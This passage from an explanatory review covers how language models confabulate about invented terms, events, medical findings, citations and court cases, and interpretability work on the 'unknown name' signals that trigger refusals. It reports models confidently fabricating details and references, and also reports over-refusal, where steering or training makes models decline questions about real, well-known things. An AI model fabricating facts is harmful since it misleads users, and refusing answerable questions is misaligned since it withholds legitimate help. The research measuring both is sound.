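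A d′ therefore depends on the foils as well as on the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) deals with this by using three grades of wrong answer to measure how well a model can judge answers to 1,929 trivia questions. One is plausible, one is on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one comes from an unrelated field. A tester could grade invented names in the same way.

### How PhantomBench makes its names

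Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created a much larger set of 62,411 invented items, derived from 17 collections of real ones.

Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law. A program made new words by joining the beginning of one real word to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with new or existing words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other items, such as "levamisole dermatitis", contain only real words.

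The remaining 25,510 are mostly names of events, with some of places and creative works. The program took a phrase that many real names share, such as "Battle for", and attached a rarer word from the same category. This produced names such as "Battle for Wagner", "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

To check that the names were new, Jung and Gonen used Infini-gram to search Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each name in four capitalization patterns. They removed the 28% of the 109,573 candidates that appeared at least once, then removed some of the names built on the same few phrases.

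Two fluent English speakers rated samples of the invented names alongside rare real ones. They found the invented events and works about as plausible as the real ones but less specific (an average of 2.6 out of 5 for the invented names and 3.6 for the real ones). Their ratings of invented and real terms did not reliably differ, but the two raters hardly agreed on which terms looked plausible, so this is weak evidence that the invented terms look genuine.

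Each item comes with four basic questions: whether it exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained, counting expressions of doubt and requests for more context as abstentions. Any other response counted as a false answer. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

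Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full set and the rest on selections of roughly 1,000 items. The four commercial models were all versions of Google's Gemini, so the results don't cover Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5 and later models.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

On the full set, the six models gave false answers to 16% of the questions about existence and 33% of those about meaning. The table shows how often a wider range of models gave false answers on a selection of 1,060 terms.

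| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, accepted only 6% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 42%. It therefore explained at least a third of the terms even though it didn't accept them as real.

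The question "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" presupposes that the term exists. People also overlook false presuppositions. In the classic example, given in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Asking whether something exists instead suggests that it may not. This probably works much like the warning to Paulhus's students, and if so, it could also make a model more likely to deny that a rare but real term exists.

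Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When was entermolecule chemistry first introduced?" also presupposes that the term exists, yet most models in the table gave far fewer false answers about dates than about meanings. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer false answers about dates (1%) than about whether a term exists (14%). Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer. In line with this, models also did worse when asked where a term's name came from, what people use it for, or which other concepts are related to it.

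Whether the name suggests an answer may matter even more. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading of "levamisole dermatitis", and one a doctor might well give. The name sometimes even suggests an answer to the question about place, because one version asks where people commonly use the term, and "in dermatology" would be a fair guess. But the name contains no clue to a date, just as "dravopril" contains no clue to when regulators approved it.

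The questions about dates are therefore the better test of confabulation. Gemini 3.6 Flash made up dates for about 14% of the terms, and some of its other false answers may have been reasonable interpretations that it stated too firmly. The 14% may be slightly low, because a reply such as "this term has no single date of origin" counts as an abstention even though it treats the term as real. Gemma 3 12B's false answers are harder to explain as reasonable interpretations, since it supplied dates for 69% of the terms.

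The pattern also holds for invented events, places and works. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 9% of them as real, described 31% and dated 14%. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it.

### Do size, reasoning or specialist training help?

Larger models know more, but in the Qwen 3 family they were better at noticing that a name was unknown only up to a certain size. The rate of false answers about where an invented event happened fell from 33% for the smallest model to 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

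Jung and Gonen also found that Llama with 70 billion parameters did much worse than Llama with 8 billion, explaining 51% of the invented terms compared with 26%. But the larger model was Llama 3.3 and the smaller was Llama 3.1. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion parameters, and the newer one accepted far more invented names (41% against 24%) and refused far fewer real questions. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from how Meta trained the newer version to respond. Within Llama 3.1, the rate of accepting invented names showed no clear trend with size. It was 13% at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion.

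Models that reason before answering did well when asked whether a term was real but badly on the other questions. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly, it accepted only 4% of the terms as real but explained 55% of all the terms. With more reasoning, it explained 41%. Its longer reasoning often exceeded the length limit, though, and Jung and Gonen counted only the answers it finished. At the medium reasoning setting, it finished 80% of the questions about meaning and 25% of those about place, so part of the improvement may reflect which questions it finished. Comparing these models with others is also a weak test of the effect of reasoning, because models from different developers differ in many other ways.

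Specialist models gave mixed results. The table shows each model's average rate of false answers to the four basic questions, which used invented terms from the model's own field.

| Field | General model | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

Training on legal or medical text evidently doesn't teach a model which terms lawyers and doctors do not use. MedGemma's large improvement shows that a specialist model can do better, but even it gave false answers nearly half the time.

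### Invented things and rare things

Jung and Gonen argue that invented entities such as the Battle for Wagner are useful tests, even though users don't need answers about them, because models treat them much like rare real entities. Users do ask about rare real entities, and the answers are hard to check.

To test this, the researchers collected real names that occur at most 15 times in Dolma and others that occur at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models abstained on each of the four questions, separately for terms and for other names, which gave 64 pairs of abstention rates for each comparison. The rates for invented things correlated strongly with those for rare things (0.78) but weakly with those for common things (0.31).

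The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare things, for example by expressing doubt or suggesting that the user meant something else. Jung and Gonen compared the mix of such responses on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance between the mixes for invented and rare things was 0.09, compared with 0.43 for invented and common things. One of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so the counts come from its own pretraining data. Its distance between invented and rare things was 0.05.

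The correlation supports using invented names to predict when a model will abstain on rare ones. It doesn't show that answers about rare things are as false as answers about invented ones, because the model may have learned something about a real term that occurs 15 times. The correlation also suggests that a model's response depends mainly on how unfamiliar a name is. If so, training a model to reject more invented names will probably make it reject more obscure real ones too.

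The results show signs of this trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented things, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Most models still abstained more on invented things than on common ones, so they weren't refusing everything. Jung and Gonen plot the two abstention rates against each other but don't calculate d′, which would have made the models easier to rank.

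### How many of the false answers are really false?

Some items might exist after all, because Dolma ends in 2023 and doesn't contain the whole web. Jung and Gonen therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,260 items with Google Search, and it reported that 104 (4.6%) existed. This count is inexact because the same model sometimes treats invented things as real. But leaving out the flagged items changed no model's rate by more than 1.2 percentage points.

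Spelling is another possible problem. "Constantflow element" isn't in Dolma, but "constant flow element" might be, and a model that reads one as the other is only correcting a typing error. At most 6.9% of the items had a real spelling variant, and leaving those out also made little difference. Sometimes, though, models substituted a different concept. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real structure in cells, without mentioning the switch.

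Reasonable interpretations are harder to deal with, because removing a few items doesn't solve the problem. The judge accepts an interpretation if the model makes clear that it is guessing. For example, "this isn't a standard term, but it would mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole" counts as an abstention, while the same reading without the first clause counts as a false answer. This rule is sensible for users, who need to know when a model is guessing, but it means the rates for meaning partly measure how a model phrases its guesses.

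Studies differ in how they treat hedged answers. Bang and colleagues asked their judge whether the model seemed to believe that the thing existed, so a hedged description could count against the model. Claude models, for example, often described an invented plant briefly and then said that this was all they could state with confidence. Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, and that researchers should report expressions of uncertainty separately. (They reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that no rewording of the question corrects.) Of the 24 researchers they surveyed who had published on hallucination, 23 agreed that confident errors and expressions of uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said that they had done this in their own work.

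Abstentions aren't always reliable either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims about related things in 11. Mistral 7B correctly called the Delta Air train crash "not a widely known aviation incident", but then made up a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. A judge that checks only whether the model abstained will score this as a success. The sample is small, but it suggests that the published rates miss some confabulation.

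All of these tests measure what a model does without looking anything up. Jung and Gonen noticed that when chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini search the web first, they often recognize that a term is invented, probably because the search finds nothing. The rates in the tables may therefore be higher than someone using such a chatbot today would see. The researchers point out that search helps less with rare terms that do return a few results, and with languages that have less material online. Hospitals and other organizations may also forbid web search for privacy reasons.

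### Invented diseases in medical cases

A doctor who asks a model about a patient rarely asks whether each test or symptom exists. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a lab test, a physical sign or a disease. Physicians checked the cases. The inventions included "Casper-Lew Syndrome", "Helkand Disease" and "renal stormblood rebound echo", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025).

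The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The models failed in 66% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 50% to nearly 83%. Medical Economics (2025) reports that a distilled version of DeepSeek did worst. The models failed slightly more often on short versions of the cases than on long ones.

These rates are higher than most of Gemini's in *PhantomBench*, though the models and the scoring differ. One likely reason is that a model has to detect one invented detail among many true ones while answering a question about something else, and the case presents that detail as an established finding.

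The researchers then added a warning to the prompt. It was a single line saying that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the team works. The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next piece of text each time, didn't help. This suggests that the false details weren't just a result of random choice.

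The fall is large, but it doesn't show that the warning made the models better at recognizing inventions. Paulhus's students also claimed to know less after a warning, partly because they became more cautious about everything. A warned model might likewise start to doubt real but unusual diseases, which could be dangerous. Including cases with rare but real findings would settle this, because d′ would rise only if the model became better at telling real findings from invented ones.

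*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) retested GPT-5. According to a summary by Respan, an AI company, GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The summary is weaker evidence than the study itself, but the figures fit the finding that newer and larger models don't always do better on invented terms. The pattern seems to differ for false statements about real medicine. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, larger models in a 2026 study also led by Omar were generally less likely to accept such statements, with some exceptions. A model can use facts about a real drug to reject a false claim about it, but it has no such facts about an invented condition like Helkand Disease.

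One objection to the 2025 study is that doctors don't deliberately enter invented diseases into their software. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the study as unlike real use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. The study's failure rates therefore don't measure how often real consultations would go wrong. But false details also get into medical records by accident, through mistyped names or faulty dictation, and the model receives the same text whether or not anyone meant to deceive it.

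Users can also create a false presupposition by leaving something out. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a study in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical questions without their accompanying images. They made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases. This rate is lower than in tests with made-up syndromes, but it is better evidence of a practical risk because forgetting to attach a scan is an ordinary mistake.

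The harm also depends on what the model makes up. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They sorted the false content by its likely consequences, which a single failure rate ignores. A dentist who follows an invented treatment protocol may injure a patient, while one who looks up an invented reference mostly wastes time.

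## What do invented papers and citations show?

References are useful for studying confabulation because a tester can look each one up in a library catalogue or search engine to see whether it was invented.

A reference also has a strict form, and a model can guess many of its parts from the topic. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis. The model returned a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a real journal, a volume number and page numbers. The reference is correctly formatted, but the article does not exist. Niimi traced the journal, the start of the title and some of the authors' names to different real publications.

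*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) likens references to the fruit fly in biology because they are a simple case that researchers can study in large numbers. The researchers labelled titles as real or invented by searching the web for the exact words. In a sample of 100 titles, each of four experts agreed with the search on at least 99.

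Researchers can test a model by having it write references and then looking them up, or by inventing a paper or court case and asking the model about it.

### References that models write

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Most of the invented articles named a real journal, and only 2% named an invented one.

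Newer models still invent many references when they can't search the web. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models to supply it in full. Of 24,518 responses, 55% gave a title the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%.

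As with invented diseases and places, a low rate of false answers is hard to interpret without the rate of abstention. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 13% and rarely declined.

The task may have been harder than usual because in 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, so the model had to find a suitable real paper where the original writers had cited none. These passages also made it possible to check whether the models were repeating published fabrications from their training data. The references they invented hardly ever resembled the published ones, so the models were apparently making up new ones.

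### Does web search solve the problem?

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT, which may search the web before it answers, on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. ChatGPT invented 7% of its 2,736 references, a far smaller share than most models did in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but fewer than half of its references were correct in every detail.

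A search tool helps only if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 33 models a search tool for questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited exist. The 13 commercial models invented almost none. Some models that rarely or never used the tool invented around 20% of the sections they cited. But several of these models were small and might have invented more than the others anyway.

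*GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent benefit from online search in 13 models, whose rates of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95%. The difference may be that a model looking for a section of a Thai statute can find the official text and copy the number. A web search on a research topic may return articles and blog posts, and the model still has to put a reference together from them.

### Three kinds of error

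A false reference can be wrong in different ways. The first and third examples in the table come from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which checked published papers on computing education. The second comes from Niimi's test.

| Error | Example | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education" | The conference |
| Real authors, false title | "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others | The authors and the journal |
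| Real paper, wrong details | "K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA", with four wrong authors | The title and the conference |

Studies differ in how they separate flawed citations from invented ones, so their rates of invented citations are hard to compare. Niimi counted the second example as a flawed reference to a real article, "Generative adversarial networks". Topaz and colleagues required a near-exact title, so they would probably have counted it as invented.

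Topaz and colleagues also checked the details of references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97% of these and the year in 96%, but the list of authors in only 52%. Usually the model gave the right first author and made up the rest. A single reference can thus combine retrieval and confabulation. Two models that are equally good at naming real papers can also differ greatly on the authors:

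| Model | Named a real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% |

A working identifier is weak evidence that a reference is sound. *Paper Pilot* (2026) pressed GPT-5.2 to cover topics that the supplied papers did not. The model fabricated 34 of 135 citations, and 27 of those had a real identifier that belonged to a different work. Preprint servers number papers in sequence, so a made-up number often belongs to some real paper.

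*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 numbered citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a law or rule that doesn't exist, but 45% pointed to a real one that didn't support the claim. Some of that 45% may be guesses that happened to match a real number, and a count of nonexistent laws would miss those guesses.

Checks for fabricated references can also fail. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 AI survey papers. The first version of its audit could not have caught nine of them, because it had extracted no citations from the papers they appeared in.

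### Do models retrieve the works people cite most?

If models retrieve references from their training data, they should do better on frequently cited papers, because those references appear in more documents. Citation frequency shouldn't matter if models only put together plausible references.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but had errors, and 17 were wholly invented. For the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). References became much more accurate from about 90 citations, and some were nearly perfect from about 1,250.

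This is good evidence of retrieval, but references to papers above the second figure can still be wrong. GPT-4.1 made errors on papers with over 10,000 citations, including the Goodfellow article, which has 19,612. Its title is much like those of several other well-known papers, and the model seems to have merged them.

The title and first author in a reference became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while the co-authors and journal improved only from about 1,000 citations. This may be because people often mention a paper by its title and first author, but give the other details only in reference lists. Topaz and colleagues similarly found that models often get the first author right and invent the others.

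Niimi found no link between a paper's citation count and whether the model gave the right year, and suggests that the model guesses the year from the topic. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the year. All four flawed references that Niimi presents as representative errors are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

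Models' answers about court cases show a similar pattern. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about US Supreme Court cases and ranked the cases' prominence by their place in the network of citations between cases. Three of the models gave far fewer false answers about the most prominent tenth of cases.

### Asking several times who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a model's own answers can reveal that a title is invented. They had each model generate 1,000 titles on computer science topics. For each title, they asked the same model three times, in separate conversations, who wrote it. The model then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped. A high average overlap suggests the work is real.

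One of the titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly whether it exists, a model may simply say yes. When asked for the authors, it gave different answers:

1. Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
2. Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
3. Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice, so the overlap is zero. All the names are plausible, and the last two people named wrote a real textbook, *Communication Complexity and Applications*.

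The test works because of how a model chooses its words. If many training documents give the same authors for a title, the model assigns those names a high probability each time. For an invented title, it has only the topic to go on, and many researchers fit the topic. If q_k is the probability that the model gives author list k, then two separate answers match with probability

P(match) = Σ q_k²,

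where the sum runs over all possible lists. If one list has a probability of 0.9, two answers match at least 81% of the time. If 20 lists are equally likely, they match only 5% of the time.

Asking GPT-4 about a title's authors gave a random real title about an 88% chance of scoring higher than a random invented one. Asking it ten times whether the title existed worked about as well (89%). Asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for all three models. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models.

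The test fails when an invented title strongly suggests particular authors. GPT-4 made up the book "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real but obscure paper if the model has stored the title but not the authors. It measures whether the model has a settled answer about who wrote the work, which is related to, but different from, whether the work exists.

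Other parts of an invented reference can also be stable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, repeated its invented titles but gave them different years and identifiers. A tester who compared only the titles would have concluded the papers were real.

Dahl and colleagues therefore used a more cautious version of the test. They asked models twice about matters such as a case's central holding, the legal rule that the court laid down, and counted only contradictions. Contradictory answers can't both be right, but the method misses errors that a model repeats, so it gives a minimum rate of false answers. That minimum was 63% for central holdings. The study extends the idea from authors to legal content, but it doesn't repeat the original test of telling real titles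 from invented ones.

### Papers and cases that testers invent

Dahl and colleagues also made up court cases, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", and gave each a citation in the right format for its court. They asked the models whether each case was real. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 80% | 97% |
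| PaLM 2 | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also asked about real cases, and both Llama 2 and GPT-4 tended to deny that those existed too, so Llama 2's perfect result is misleading. GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias and accepted almost any case as real. In signal detection terms, these models differed more in their threshold for accepting a case than in their ability to tell real cases from invented ones. All four models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but tests like this still need real cases as a control.

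eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) reports an informal test without that control. ChatGPT described all eight of the nonexistent cases that Ball asked about. In one reply, it said that the exact text was difficult to locate, then suggested how the court had probably ruled.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) put such questions to commercial legal research tools. Two questions asked about the career of the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. Ten asked for cases supporting absurd rules, for example that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. A tool could pass by saying that no such case exists, or by describing the closest real case and explaining the difference. Wilgarten is a weaker test than a newly invented judge, because he had appeared in print by 1989 and a model might have learned that he is fictional.

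A model can also choose a wrong authority when every option is real. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding in 38% of these items, and GPT-4o-mini in 86%. All six text-generating models made the opposite mistake much less often, wrongly answering "none" less than 8% of the time when the right holding was present.

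Demir also used invented names to test whether the models were retrieving their answers from memory. On 406 items, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74% of the time when it saw only the case's citation, compared with 20% for random guessing, so it had evidently stored a great deal about these cases. But it mostly didn't need that knowledge when it had the full passage. Replacing all the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered its score only from 89% to 86%.

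Other researchers use an invented paper to support a claim instead of asking about the paper itself. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) paired false medical claims with fabricated studies or guidelines, and included a version with no source as a control. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in a study of this kind, which varied the sources and their timing, fabricated sources made models agree more when they came with the question and less when they came after the model had answered.

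A model that rejects a false claim citing a fabricated source may have recognized either the claim or the source as false. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) therefore pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also presents each claim without a citation. This design also shows whether a fabricated citation leads a model to reject a true claim.

### Do the results apply to other questions?

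Rates of invented references don't predict how often a model will make things up on other subjects. Dahl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on about 14% of general questions. The rate was far higher on most of their harder legal questions.

The prompts also matter. Topaz and colleagues required a complete reference, including an identifier, whereas a model in an ordinary conversation might mention only a title or cite nothing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for always asking for citations, and adds a control prompt that doesn't ask for them.

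Even when a reference is real, the claim it is cited for may be false. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A search tool that checks only whether a case exists would miss these errors.

It is also unclear how well the consistency test works outside references. An author list is short and fixed, so two different lists for the same paper are a clear sign that the model may have invented it. But two descriptions of an invented disease can differ without contradicting each other, since one may cover the symptoms and the other the treatment. Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking for notable, distinguishing details instead, but they didn't test this. They also point out that without access to the training data, it may be impossible to tell whether a model made up such a detail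 or learned it from a document.

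## Why do models make up an answer about a name they do not know?

Asking a model about invented things shows how often it makes up an answer, but not why. To find out why, some researchers have examined models' internal activity and found a signal that tracks whether a name is familiar. Others argue that the way developers score models rewards guessing.

### A signal for unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known to a model if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The unknown names therefore belonged mostly to real things that the model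 had learned little about.

At each subword piece, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where x is the activity, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the amount of that direction present. There are thousands of directions to choose from, but the autoencoder's training penalizes every amount above zero, so only a few are present at a time. Researchers call each one a feature, and many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone.

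Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To avoid choosing a feature that worked only for films, for example, they picked the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

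As a check, they tried the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "unknown" feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the "known" feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The signal goes in the right direction, but the "unknown" feature missed between a quarter and a half of the new songs, although some of the titles may have been in the training data. The features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each piece of text was, so they don't simply detect improbable text.

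### Turning refusals on and off

To test whether a model uses this signal, the researchers changed it while the model was processing a question. They used steering, which means adding some of a feature's direction to the model's activity. Kim and Lee used a similar method to make models switch between "a" and "an".

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one case the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Altering the model so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals.

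The effects were weaker in the other two models. In Llama, adding the "known" direction didn't lower refusals at all. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity, and a change that is too large stops working. Without any change, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Adding a moderate amount of the "unknown" direction made it refuse, but adding more made it describe him as a professional soccer player, although the question came from a set about basketball players.

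The "unknown" direction seems to interfere with recall as well as prompting a refusal. Some components of a model, called attention heads, carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less on known names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base models, before any chat training, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat models. They suggest that chat training used a signal that was already there.

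### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of the model using 30 million features, mapped how the features affected one another, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

One test used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologized and said that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers describe the process behind the refusal as follows:

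1. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the first group.
3. If the model recognizes the name, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active.
4. These suppress both earlier groups, and the model answers.

In this account, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and recognizing a name turns that default off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in a question about Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

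Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large to have any effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are among these successes.

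### A familiar name without the fact

The same process can explain some confabulations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

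Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model refused to answer. The features had apparently responded to his name, but the question was about his papers. A name can appear thousands of times in the training data without the model learning which papers the person wrote. Recognizing the name then turns off the refusal, and the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce, in this case a famous paper from the right field.

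This could also be why models more readily accept invented names made of real parts, such as the mixed species names in the tests by Bang and colleagues or "levamisole dermatitis" in *PhantomBench*. Neither study examined the models' internal activity, so this is a guess.

### Does every model refuse by default?

A model can have a strong internal signal of whether a name is familiar and still almost never refuse to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. A simple classifier could separate famous from invented names almost perfectly using the models' activity before they began to answer, even in the smallest model. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented, the models refused twice and hedged once.

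Even when a model recognized a name, it didn't necessarily have reliable facts about it. The largest model answered correctly every time for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered 12 models from four families. Only Gemma-4-12B refused questions without steering. Shifting its activity one way along a familiarity direction raised its refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. This result is stronger than the one Ferrando and colleagues got for older Gemma models, because the direction worked fully both ways. Still, familiarity didn't explain every refusal. Among famous athletes, the model tended to refuse questions about those with the lowest familiarity scores, but the scores didn't predict which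 obscure or invented athletes it would refuse questions about.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. This model usually tries to answer, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. Kazei found a direction that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then steered the model on 30 questions of each kind:

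| Original reply | Result measured | Steered away from refusal | Not steered | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Refuses | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Refuses | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | Still correct | 100% | 100% | 57% |

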